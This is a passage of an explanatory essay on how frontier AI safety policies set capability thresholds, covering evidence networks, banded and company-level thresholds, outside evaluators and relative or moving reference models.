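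A network's main benefit is that it can keep analysts from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%, and it then passes two tests. Models with the ability are four times as likely to pass either test as models without it. If the tests are independent, the chance rises to 64%. If the second test only repeats what the first one measured, the chance rises to 31%. A checklist that counts passes would give both cases the same score.

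A network's output can also change when the world changes but the model doesn't, for example when better filters stop more phishing. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and where data are scarce they have to come from expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a specific threshold, so the developer or a regulator would still have to decide what level of risk calls for action.

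### Bands, whole companies and outside judges

With a single threshold, a small measurement error can determine whether a developer applies full safeguards or none. A series of thresholds makes such an error less harmful because crossing each one adds a smaller response. In the 40-hour example, a developer might test more often from 6 hours, limit access from 12, and apply full safeguards from 24.

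Bands don't make verdicts more accurate. If each band is one doubling wide and measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, about 39% of models will land in the wrong band. Fewer than 1% will be more than one band out, though, so most errors will do little harm. Bands twice as wide would cut the share in the wrong band to 20%, but each mistake would do more harm. Every extra boundary also gives people something else to dispute. The scheme works only if the policy specifies exactly what the developer must do in each band.

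For automated research, it may be better to judge the company as a whole than any single model. Many models and agents working together can speed up research even if none of them could replace a researcher, and some of them are never released publicly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that the first two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

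A company-level verdict makes it less clear what has to change, because no particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's verdict can even rest on acceleration that the company only expects. A rule about activities might be easier to apply. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Auditors would then classify work instead of measuring ability. The definition of capabilities work has to hold up when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress.

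Whatever the basis for a judgement, someone other than the developer can make it. Under METR's template, a committee and an outside organisation together decide which abilities the evidence rules out. The template also requires action when the evidence stays unclear. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts further frontier development until it can.

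Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk teams, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Access alone won't convince the public if the company redacts most of the key evidence, as happened in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Using outside evaluators can remove the developer's conflict of interest, but it doesn't make noisy measurements precise.

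### Thresholds relative to existing models

A policy can avoid much of the difficulty by using an existing model's capability as the threshold. Deciding whether a new model crosses it then means ranking the two models, so errors they share cancel out and nobody has to determine what level of capability is dangerous.

To count as "pre-frontier" under METR's template, a model must score below the best models of early 2024 on every listed benchmark, and well below both reference models and human experts on tests of dangerous knowledge. On one test about laboratory protocols, for example, the reference scores are 57.4% for GPT-4o and 79% for a human expert. Requiring a low score on every benchmark causes some false alarms. If a model's true ability is below the line on ten benchmarks, but it has an independent 5% chance of exceeding each one by luck, it will fail the requirement 40% of the time.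 These false alarms are tolerable because they lead only to more thorough testing.

The reference model for a relative threshold has to be one that people have good reason to consider safe, such as a model that the public has used for a long time without serious harm. Relative thresholds save a lot of work for developers behind the frontier, because their models score below the reference. The leading developer saves almost no work, because its newest model scores above every available reference.

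Relative thresholds are weakest when the reference moves, because risk can then rise step by step without any model crossing the threshold. If a policy allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the best model already available, risk can more than triple over 12 releases that all comply. The same could happen with a capability index. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4. A hypothetical rule that required new tests only for a rise of more than 5 points over the previous release would have exempted both later models, although the total rise was 9.5 points.

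Some company policies measure a threshold against a baseline that changes over time. Amazon's threshold for hacking, which Jackson and colleagues quote, requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a model has to be more capable to cross it as public tools improve. A reasonable argument for this is that one developer prevents little harm by withholding help that attackers can already get elsewhere. But each developer's releases become part of the next one's baseline. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar pressure on companies to match a competitor that adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers.

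Comparing risk with a fixed reference keeps a threshold from drifting. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons uses a world without generative AI as its reference, which doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. But that world gets harder to observe every year as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools that a control group would use. A named model is an easier reference to use, as long as its developer keeps a copy that evaluators can run on new tests.

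Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers wait a set number of days before using a newly trained model for AI research if it advances the frontier. This rule uses a moving reference, so a developer only has to know whether the new model is better than its predecessors, and a false alarm delays that use by a few days. Every new leader triggers the wait again, however small its lead, so risk does not build up unnoticed. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power and ranks delays of this kind second. The wait is useful only if evaluators spend it testing the model, and when it ends, someone still has to decide whether the model is safe to use.
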